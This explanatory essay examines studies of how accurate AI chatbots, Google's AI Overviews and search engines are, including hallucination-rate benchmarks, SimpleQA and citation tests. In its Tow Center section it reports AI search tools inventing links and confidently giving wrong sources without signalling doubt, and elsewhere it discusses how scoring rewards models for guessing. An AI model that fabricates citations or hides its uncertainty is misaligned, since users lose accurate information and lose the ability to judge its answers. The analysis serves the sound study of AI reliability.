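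The uneven split also makes the headline accuracies look better than they are. Of the 12,165 answers, 8,385 are "yes" and 3,780 are "no", so a program that answered "yes" to every question would be right 68.9 percent of the time. The nine systems' conditional accuracies of 73.2–78.9 percent are only 4 to 10 percentage points higher. On end-to-end accuracy, the program would beat every system except Baidu's search engine, though it would beat Bing China by less than a percentage point.

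Scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately shows that the always-yes program is useless, since it gets 100 percent on the first group and 0 on the second, an average of 50. A search engine that is right on 90 percent of the "yes" questions and 40 percent of the "no" questions, which is roughly typical of the three, averages 65. Its accuracy on the full set is about 75 percent, but would fall to about 56 percent if the proportions of "yes" and "no" questions were reversed.

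### Ten chances against one

The difference in uncertainty rates, which drives the end-to-end ranking, is due in large part to the test's design. A model had one chance to give a definite answer and was explicitly invited to decline. The lazy user could read up to ten pages, stopping at the first that gave a definite answer. If each page independently had only a 30 percent chance of containing one, the lazy user would still find one 97 percent of the time.

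Qwen-Max could also have raised its score by guessing yes or no at random instead of replying "uncertain". On average, half of those guesses would have been right, which would have raised its end-to-end accuracy from 33.7 to about 62 percent and moved it from last place to third, just ahead of Sogou's search engine. The share of questions it answered wrongly would also have risen, from 9 to about 38 percent.

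This helps explain why the models came out ahead in the Santiago study and behind in this one. The Santiago prompt ruled out non-answers, so the models got points for every lucky guess, while the Chinese prompt allowed non-answers, which could lose them those points. The models, questions and languages differ too, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Neither prompt is much like the way people use a chatbot, though. Most people would expect an explanation with some hedging, and might work out an answer from it, which they couldn't do from a one-word "uncertain".

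The comparison also leaves out chatbots with web access. The search engines and summaries used results from the web in early 2026, while the models relied only on their training. DeepSeek or Qwen in an app with search switched on is a different system from the one in the table.

### DeepSeek-R1 as judge and contestant

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the nine systems tested, but it also selected the questions, produced the answer key, and helped label the search results and summaries. Qwen-Max also did some of the labelling and was tested. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could introduce bias.

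DeepSeek-R1 helped produce the answer key it was tested on, which could have given it an advantage, but any advantage was small because it had the lowest conditional accuracy of the nine. Its role could also bias the results in favour of the search engines and summaries. DeepSeek-R1 used almost the same instructions to read the passages behind the key as it later used to read the search results. If it tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, such as one with a double negative, it could make the same mistake both times and mark a wrong label as correct. The vote with two other models would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

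To test the labels, three people marked 300 search results and 300 summaries by hand. The models' labels matched theirs for 86 percent of the summaries and 80 percent of the search results. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for the summaries and 0.66 for the search results. The three people also agreed less with each other about search results than about summaries, scoring 0.47 and 0.71 on a similar scale for three judges.

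That makes sense, since a web page may discuss a question at length without giving a clear answer, while a summary is written to answer it. But it means that one in five labels for the search results was doubtful, in a study where the search engines' conditional accuracies differ by about one point. With 12,165 questions, chance alone moves an accuracy by less than one point either way, but errors in the labels could still put all the figures off by several points. The large differences, such as the gap between "yes" and "no" questions and Qwen-Max's many uncertain replies, are safer to rely on than the order of systems with similar scores. Qwen-Max's uncertainty rate is especially safe because its one-word replies needed no labelling.

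### The "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience

Newer models also differ in how readily they decline to answer, and one of the most widely quoted error figures of late 2026 measures this. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the test as 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The models answer in their own words without tools, so they can't search the web. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

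The company's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving part of the answer. "Hallucination" here means a false answer, whether or not any source supports it.

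Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives the latest rates as 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 percent in late October, around the time Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models had far lower rates, at 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

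It is easy to read 59 percent as meaning that more than half of Astra's answers are false. Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show why that is a mistake:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 6 |
| Not attempted | 4 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong answers, of definite answers | 6 ÷ 96 = 6% | 6 ÷ 46 = 13% |

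The two models give the same number of false answers, but A's hallucination rate is six times B's. When B answers, it is wrong twice as often as A. Someone choosing by hallucination rate alone would pick B and get 40 correct answers instead of 90. B is better at recognising questions it can't answer, which has some value, but it also has many more of them than A.

Readers can calculate the real models' percentages of wrong answers from other figures on the results page. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, and only one combination of correct and incorrect answers fits both. The same method works for Claude Opus 5.5, which has a net score of 48. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is missing, but readers can calculate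 it from the model's net score of 46 and accuracy of 68 percent. The calculated figures are approximate.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Carbon's 11 percent therefore means about one wrong answer in 20 questions, and Opus 5.5's 50 percent means about one in six. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the page but was wrong more than four times as often as Carbon. Artificial Analysis reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. If Astra was at least as accurate as the older Fable 5.1, at 68 percent, it was wrong on no more than about 19 percent of all questions.

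The questions are hard on purpose, and when the company revised the test in October 2026, it removed many that most models could answer, so these shares are not error rates for everyday use either. Web access would also change the results. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 earlier models on one set of questions from memory and on another with a search tool. All 15 were more accurate on the second set. GPT-5 scored 55.8 percent from memory and 77.7 percent with search, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 and 73.2 percent. The gaps don't measure what search adds, because the questions differ and the team had picked the from-memory ones for their difficulty. But they do suggest that results from a test without web access are a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that has it.

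### Rates that don't compare

The October revision cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions. In September, on the old version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent on the new version. The newer model may guess more, but these two rates can't establish that because the questions changed between the measurements.

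OpenAI has published a "hallucination rate" of its own, with much lower values. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), archived copies of the company's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent and, a few hours later, 2 percent. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent on the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. The published hallucination rates are therefore 2 and 51 percent for Astra, and 9.4 and 92 percent for Sol. Careless measurement alone can't explain differences that large. The two companies were measuring different things under the same name. The newer model did better on both measures.

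### The reward for guessing

Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that giving credit only for right answers on tests rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, and added that this scoring also gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model should always guess. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and declining is the better choice. Under this rule, guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

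According to Artificial Analysis, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test appeared in November 2025, so their net scores were negative. A year later, Carbon scored 54 on a version with most of the easy questions removed. This large improvement came partly from greater knowledge and partly from less guessing.

End-to-end accuracy in the Chinese study has the flaw this argument describes, since it treats "uncertain" and a wrong answer alike. But even with wrong answers subtracted, Qwen-Max would score about 25 (33.7 − 9.0), the lowest of the nine, while Baidu's search engine would get 48. The program that always replies "yes" would get 38, more than any of the three models. A guess on a yes-or-no question is often more likely to be right than wrong, so a one-point penalty does little to discourage guessing.

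If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.6 times the credit for a right one, Qwen-Max overtakes Baidu's search engine and every other system in the study. A wrong answer about whether BB cream counts as a foundation does little harm, so a person asking that does better with the search engine. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may well set the penalty for a wrong "yes" much higher than 2.6, and would then be better off with Qwen-Max, which usually declines to answer.

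## The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews

The AI summaries in the Chinese study were right about 74 percent of the time when they gave a definite answer. The best-known test of Google's AI Overviews found a higher figure, 91 percent, on short questions about names, dates and numbers. The AI start-up Oumi ran the test for The New York Times, which published the results in an article in April 2026. The Miami Herald also ran the article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

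The start-up ran the 4,326 questions from a public test called SimpleQA through Google twice. In October 2025, when Google used a model called Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85 percent of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3, 91 percent were correct.

### How OpenAI chose the questions

Like AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's SimpleQA is meant to test what language models know without looking anything up. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted questions with a single, indisputable answer that would never change, which ruled out questions such as "How many moons does Saturn have?" They included a question about the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

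OpenAI's AI trainers wrote each question, along with an answer and a link to a supporting page. They then looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if all the supporting pages came from one website.

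SimpleQA was a hard test for models working from memory. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, got 38.2 percent right. But every answer is on at least two websites, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so a system that searches the web, as AI Overviews do, has a big advantage.

Some of the reference answers are faulty. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues traced 2.8 percent of the results to real problems with the data, such as a question that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. They estimated the test's overall error rate at about 3 percent.

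### How Oumi collected and marked the overviews

Oumi describes a pipeline with five main steps:

1. A program typed the question into Google in an ordinary browser. If no AI Overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.
2. When an overview appeared, the program expanded it, took a screenshot and saved the links. Text-recognition software converted the screenshot to text.
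3. The program downloaded the cited pages. Most links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the questions for which every link did so and the program could find the passage.
4. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer and marked it correct or incorrect.
5. HallOumi++, Oumi's own model for detecting unsupported claims, checked each sentence of the overview against the cited passages.

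People then checked a small sample of the two models' verdicts, and Oumi used the error rates they found to adjust its estimates. On 25 correct overviews, which are few for assessing a model's reliability, HallOumi++ had no false positives and a false negative rate of about 3 percent.

Because searches were repeated, the test can't measure how often Google shows an overview. If Google tends to withhold an overview when its systems have lower confidence in the answer, retrying would also bring in weaker overviews that most users never see, making the 91 percent accuracy figure slightly too low. The third step could have shifted the figure in either direction, because it excluded every overview that cited a PDF or a page as a whole.

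Each result also comes from a single search, and an overview can change from one search to the next, as the one on whether Soria borders Navarre did. This has little effect on an average over thousands of questions, but someone who looks up a SimpleQA question today may not see the answer that GPT-5 marked.

### Correct answers without full support

The fifth step measured something different from accuracy. An overview counted as fully supported only if the cited passages bore out every claim in it. In October, 37 percent of the correct overviews failed this test, and in February 56 percent did. Combining these shares with the accuracy figures gives the following approximate breakdown, in percent of all the overviews assessed:

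| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 9 |

Oumi calls an overview "trustworthy" if it is both correct and fully supported. It reports that 39 percent met that definition in February, which matches the table apart from rounding. By that definition 61 percent were untrustworthy, but the headline is "Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy". The 50 percent is closer to the share that was correct but not fully supported.

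Google's summaries became more accurate but harder to verify over the same four months. The 56 percent may overstate how often users couldn't confirm the answer to their question, because Oumi judged accuracy only by the one answer SimpleQA supplies for each question, while HallOumi++ checked whether the cited pages supported everything in the overview. An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening, with a link that confirms it, still fails the support test if it adds an address that is on none of the cited pages. Longer overviews have more chances to fail in this way, so some of the rise could be due to Gemini 3 writing more.

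The extra claims can also be false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. A grader who checked only the age would mark that overview correct.

A cited source can also appear to support a wrong answer. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. One of the three pages it cited was a Wikipedia article that gave both years, so a reader who checked the link could have found 1987 there and thought the answer was right.

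### One claim in three, or one in nine

When Oumi checked individual claims instead of whole overviews, it found that the cited passages did not support 33 percent of the claims. Oumi calls these unsupported claims hallucinations, though many of them may be true. At almost the same time, a team at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 11.0 percent of claims lacked support (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*).

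The study's queries came from Google's list of trending searches. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 of them and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of the claims, and a cited page contradicted another 2.7 percent. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. For another 1.4 percent of the claims, the sources conflicted with each other.

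A third study, from Northwestern University, helps explain the gap because it shares some features with each of the other two. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used the public version of HallOumi to check the statements that had citations.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
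| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches | Long health questions |
| Text used for checking | Cited passages | Full text of all cited pages | Pages cited for the statement |
| Checking model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Claims supported | 67% | 89% | 47%, or 57% after correction |

The most obvious difference between the first two studies is that Oumi checked facts against the linked passage, while the Washington University study used the whole page. If a fact is in the third paragraph of a page and the link points to the first, it counts as unsupported under Oumi's method and supported under the Washington University method. This can't fully explain the different results, since the Northwestern team also checked pages rather than passages and got the lowest figure of all.

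The choice of checking model clearly affects the results. When people at Northwestern marked 100 statements by hand, they judged 67 percent supported, while HallOumi accepted 54 percent, so Agnoli and colleagues raised their overall estimate from 47 to 57 percent, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 percent. Oumi used a newer version of HallOumi that may be less strict, as its own small check suggests. The Washington University team deliberately used a more lenient standard. It counted a claim as supported even if a source backed it only in broader terms, which added about 4 percentage points.

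The size of a claim also affects the share counted as unsupported. HallOumi++ checked whole sentences, so one unsupported detail can make an entire sentence count as unsupported. If the same sentence were split into three facts, two would count as supported and one as unsupported.

The studies also used different kinds of questions. Trending searches concern events that many news sites have just covered, and half of the Washington University queries were about sport. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts that may be on only a few pages. Topic alone explains little of the difference in results, because in health overviews Xu and colleagues found 95 percent of claims supported, while the Northwestern team found about half. But the Northwestern questions came from a test of medical chatbots and had a median length of 31 words, far longer than a typical search.

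The figure of one in nine probably overstates the share of unsupported claims in the overviews it describes. Xu and colleagues couldn't read cited posts on social media. They calculate that the unsupported share would fall to about 5 percent if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the temperature on a page had often changed by the time the team downloaded it.

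The first two studies nearly agree when measured per overview. In the Washington University study, 42 percent of overviews were free of unsupported claims, compared with 44 percent of Oumi's correct overviews in February. The Washington University overviews contained 13 claims on average, so most had at least one unsupported claim even though only one claim in nine was unsupported.

Oumi doesn't state how many of the 4,326 questions passed its filter, but the number of cited pages gives a hint. Xu and colleagues found about eight cited pages per overview. The Times article mentions 5,380 cited sources in Oumi's analysis. At eight per overview, these would come from fewer than 700 overviews, although the 5,380 might count each page only once. Even with 700 overviews per round, the rise from 85 to 91 percent would be too large to put down to chance.

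A poorly supported answer is harder to check but may be no less likely to be right. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between an overview's grade and the share of its statements that had support. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves, or may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards, but the study doesn't establish which.

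### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times article multiplied the error rate by the number of Google searches, more than 5 trillion a year, and arrived at "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation is short:

5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9 percent ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Ortiz (2026) points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that many don't, which makes the totals hard to estimate. Several studies and companies have measured how often overviews appear, and their figures differ widely.

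Grossman, Smith and colleagues entered 11,500 queries in December 2025 and got an overview for 65.6 percent of them (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). That average depends on the mix of queries they chose. Overviews appeared for 94.6 percent of complex questions taken from a Reddit forum but only 17.4 percent of product searches from Amazon. The share was 51.5 percent for the 5,000 real search queries, which the team considers the most representative part of its sample. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports somewhat lower figures from commercial trackers for July 2026, about 43 percent from Similarweb and 48 percent from Semrush.

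Keeping the 9 percent error rate and changing only the share of searches with an overview gives these totals:

| Searches with an overview | Basis | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumed in the Times calculation | 51 million |
| 65.6% | Grossman and colleagues, all queries | 34 million |
| 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues, real queries | 26 million |
| 43–48% | Commercial trackers | 22–25 million |
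| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches | 7 million |

The figure of "tens of millions" holds in every row of the table except the last, which covers trending searches. Those are a special case because they are mostly short and about breaking news. In the Washington University data, overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. The overall share rose from 13.7 to 16.0 percent when the team counted each repeated query once, so a rate for distinct queries differs somewhat from a rate for all searches.

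The 9 percent error rate is the weaker assumption because it comes from SimpleQA, and the error rate for ordinary searches is unknown. If overviews appear on 51.5 percent of searches, the hourly total is below 20 million for error rates under 6.8 percent and below 10 million for rates under 3.4 percent.

AI Overviews could well have a lower error rate on ordinary searches than on SimpleQA. Many people are looking for a shop, a login page or a well-known fact, whereas OpenAI removed from SimpleQA any question that all four of its models answered correctly. But real questions can also be difficult in ways that SimpleQA leaves out, because they can be vague, disputed or about very recent events. Hours before a boxing match, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", a trending query. The overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one,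 a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had him winning. SimpleQA could not have caught this error because it only includes questions whose answers don't change.

The error rate also depends heavily on how answers are marked, as the results for health questions show. GPT-4.1 judged that 93.4 percent of the Northwestern overviews it marked for factual accuracy contained no errors. For 2,065 questions, however, physicians had named in advance an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. Both figures describe Google's health answers in the same week, and multiplying either by 5 trillion would be as arbitrary as using the 9 percent.

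### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. In a fuller statement to Ortiz, it objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

The complaint about unrepresentative questions is fair for the hourly total. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called it "somewhat valid" but defended testing the product through its normal interface, since Google offers outsiders no better access. Google could settle the matter by publishing error rates for a random sample of real searches. According to David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, whom Ortiz also interviewed, Google has published no comprehensive accuracy data that others have verified.

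Oumi answers the objection to AI grading by noting that all measurements have errors, that checking a sample by hand makes it possible to estimate them, and that Google itself uses AI judges. This answer is convincing for the 91 percent figure. It is easy to decide whether an overview contains the name "Michio Sugeno", and when OpenAI's team read 300 replies that a ChatGPT grader had marked, they disagreed with only two of its marks. The objection is stronger against the 67 percent and 56 percent figures, because it is harder to decide whether a passage supports a sentence, as the Northwestern results for HallOumi show.

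SimpleQA contains some wrong answers, and Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a smaller version made by its own researchers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found many near-duplicates in the original, including 119 questions about the founding of towns in Colombia. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing overlaps, balancing the topics, and dropping questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' crawlers. They also corrected or removed questions with doubtful answers and set an acceptable range for numerical answers.

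Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of SimpleQA differ by no more than about 3 percent, and leaves readers to decide whether it should have tested a Google product on a Google dataset. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because errors in the original answer key did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, and a harder selection of questions happened to cancel most of the effect. Haas and colleagues published the model's score after each stage of their revision, using a measure that combines end-to-end and conditional accuracy. Repairing the answer key raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing the easiest questions to keep the test difficult then lowered it to 55.6, close to the 55.1 on the original SimpleQA.

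It is hard to estimate how much of the 9 percent comes from faulty reference answers. If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, as OpenAI believes, they could account for up to a third of the overviews marked incorrect. The true share of faulty answers may be higher than 3 percent. Google's researchers removed 145 of their 1,218 remaining questions (12 percent) in the stages that dealt with conflicting sources. But they had already repeatedly favoured questions that leading models got wrong. Good models are marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty, so the remaining questions probably included a larger share of faulty answers than the full set.

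Using SimpleQA Verified would not have met Google's other objection, because its questions are as unlike ordinary searches as those in SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues also intended it for models without a search tool. Another figure in the Times article, that Gemini 3 on its own was incorrect 28 percent of the time, probably comes from SimpleQA Verified, on which Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1 percent right. The remaining 28 percent includes any questions the model declined to answer, so it does not support TechSpot's claim that Gemini 3 "hallucinates 28 percent of the time".

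### The missing search arm

Oumi's test did not compare the overviews with ordinary search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* identifies this as the study's gap, because web pages are often wrong too, and what matters is whether the overviews leave people with more correct information than they would otherwise have. The overviews make Google less accurate if people reading the top links would have found the right answer to 95 percent of the SimpleQA questions, but clearly more accurate if they would have found it for only 80 percent.

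The published examples don't consistently favour either the overviews or the links. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death, so a reader of the links would have done better. The three links that Google cited for the question about the Bob Marley museum were less helpful. They were the Wikipedia article with two different years, a Facebook post with no opening date, and a travel blog that was inexact about the date.

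Checking the cited pages can't show how accurate ordinary search results are, because overviews often cite pages that a searcher would not otherwise have read. In the Northwestern study, the overviews cited only 44.4 percent of the top five traditional results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results.

Comparisons of source quality are a partial substitute for comparisons of accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in overviews had higher credibility ratings than the first page of results as a whole, while Agnoli and colleagues found that their quality was slightly lower than that of the top five results. The findings are compatible, because Xu's team also found that the top three links rated slightly higher than the overviews' sources. The first page as a whole rated lower because half of its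 links led to social media and similar sites. However, a website's credibility rating doesn't show whether it contains the answer.

The Chinese study found similar conditional accuracy for search summaries and links, but this may not hold for Google or for questions about names and dates. Comparing Google's overviews with its links would be fairly simple. Researchers could save the overview and top links for each SimpleQA question, have a model extract the answer from each page, and apply the Santiago team's simulated lazy and diligent users. Traditional search might do well because SimpleQA's answers are mostly on Wikipedia, which tends to rank high. The comparison should include questions that produce no overview, since Google shows only links for many searches.

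## Tracing quoted news passages to their source

Oumi's test had no search results to compare with the overviews. In a test from early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools quoted passages from news articles and asked where each passage came from. The researchers used Google for comparison, but they chose only passages whose source Google could find. Together the AI tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly.

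### Eight tools and 200 passages

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, researchers chose 20 news publishers, drew ten articles at random from each and picked a passage from every article by hand. They gave all 200 passages to ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of xAI's Grok. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

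The researchers marked every answer by hand on whether it gave the right article, publisher and link. They did not mark the date. The examples in this table are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | All three right | The right article and publisher, with a working link |
| Correct but incomplete | Some right, the rest missing | The right article and publisher, no link |
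| Partially incorrect | Some right, some wrong | The right article and publisher, with a link to an error page |
| Completely incorrect | All three wrong or missing | Another newspaper's article on the same event |
| Not provided | No information | "I couldn't find this article" |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher bars the tool's crawler | – |

This scale is strict about links. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and Grok often made up the link even when it had identified the article. The 60 percent figure probably combines both "incorrect" labels. If so, it includes answers with the right headline and a dead link. A dead link loses the publisher visitors, but a reader who only wanted to know where a quotation came from could search for the headline.

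Perplexity had the lowest error rate, answering 37 percent of queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer. It signalled doubt in only 15 answers, so at least 119 of its 134 mistakes came without warning. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. Because the error rates are shares of all queries, Copilot's would have been below 50 percent even if all its answers had been wrong.

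The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers and more wrong answers than their free counterparts because they declined to answer less often.

Lack of access could explain some of the failures, but access was a poor predictor of performance. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers not to visit their sites, and the researchers expected a tool to decline to answer when a publisher had blocked it. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 passages from publishers that blocked its crawler, while Copilot, which none of the 20 publishers blocked, declined the most. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, yet Gemini gave only one fully correct answer in the whole test. It also refused to answer about some passages because they seemed to be about politics.

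### Passages that Google could already find

The researchers chose only passages for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results. This selection guaranteed Google a 100 percent success rate, so that rate isn't a finding about Google.

A filter like this can hide a lot. Suppose someone draws 100 passages at random and Google finds the source of 70.

| | Google finds the source | Google misses it | All passages |
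|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Google correct | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Chatbot correct | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The chatbot does slightly better than Google across all 100 passages. But if a test kept only the first column, Google would score 100 percent and the chatbot 71 percent.

Leaving out the passages that Google missed can't have reversed the finding that the tools did worse than search, unless Google is surprisingly bad at finding quotations. The eight tools were right on fewer than 40 percent of the passages in the test. Even if they could identify every passage that Google misses, Google would have to miss more than three in eight of all passages for the average tool to match its accuracy. That is hard to believe, because finding a page that contains an exact string of words is what a search index does best.

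The 60 percent error rate can't be assumed to hold for everything people ask these tools. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask for its web address, and CJR concedes that the design may not reflect typical use. The task is also unusually strict, because only one page is the original of a given article, whereas hundreds of pages can answer a question like "Who won the election?"

Google also had three chances per passage, while each tool had one. Sites such as Yahoo News carry copies of many articles, and Perplexity Pro cited copies for three of the ten passages from the Texas Tribune. A passage still qualified for the test if Google ranked two copies above the original, although a person who clicked the top link would then have named the wrong source too. The test has no human baseline because nobody measured how often people would have picked the right link.

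Filtering the questions also made SimpleQA harder for OpenAI's models and probably made the Chinese study easier for search engines. When researchers select questions by whether a system can answer them, that system's score partly reflects the selection. The other systems' scores are still informative, but only about the kind of question selected.

### The 60 percent figure and newer tools

The figure lost some of its context as news outlets repeated it. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, specified that the tools were wrong "when citing news". Many of the errors were wrong or broken references to real articles, but Gizmodo wrote that the models produced false information for 60 percent of the test queries, which sounds as if they made false claims about the world.

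The figure is also too old to serve as evidence about the tools of late 2026. The researchers ran the test in February 2025, when Grok 3 was still in beta. They put each passage to each tool only once, and CJR warns that the same prompts would probably produce different outputs on another day.

Later tests with newer models have mostly asked about the news itself. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that WIRED asked several AI tools about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and got some wildly inaccurate answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used a larger set of multiple-choice questions about same-day news and found much better results for models with web search. Gemini 3 Pro was right 93.7 percent of the time and GPT-5 85.0 percent. The multiple-choice format raises these scores somewhat,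 since a model can guess the right answer.

The same study gives a reason not to infer accuracy from citations. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the six models, 84.7 percent, but the third-highest accuracy. GPT-5 cited pages more often, at 97.8 percent, but was less accurate. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31 across all the models. With only six, it would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could still exist.

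### Politicians looked up with ChatGPT or Google

A study from University College Dublin includes the human baseline that the Tow Center test lacked. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 50 people in India and 64 postgraduate students in Ireland to look up LGBTQIA+ politicians in their own country. About half used Google, and the others wrote their own prompts for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021. Everyone had up to two hours.

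| Elected LGBTQIA+ representatives in | Correct with ChatGPT | Correct with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Indian state assemblies | 3 of 25 (12%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Indian parliament | 12 of 25 (48%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Indian village councils | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Irish county councils | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Irish parliament | 1 of 34 (3%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| European Parliament, for Ireland | 1 of 34 (3%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
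| Office of Irish prime minister or deputy | 8 of 34 (24%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Google users did better on every question, but in Ireland they were right only about half the time overall. Jacob and colleagues had chosen politicians whose details they thought a search engine would easily find. Even when a page with the answer is on the first screen, people can miss it, misread it or give up, so a 100 percent score for Google is weak evidence that its users will get the right answer.

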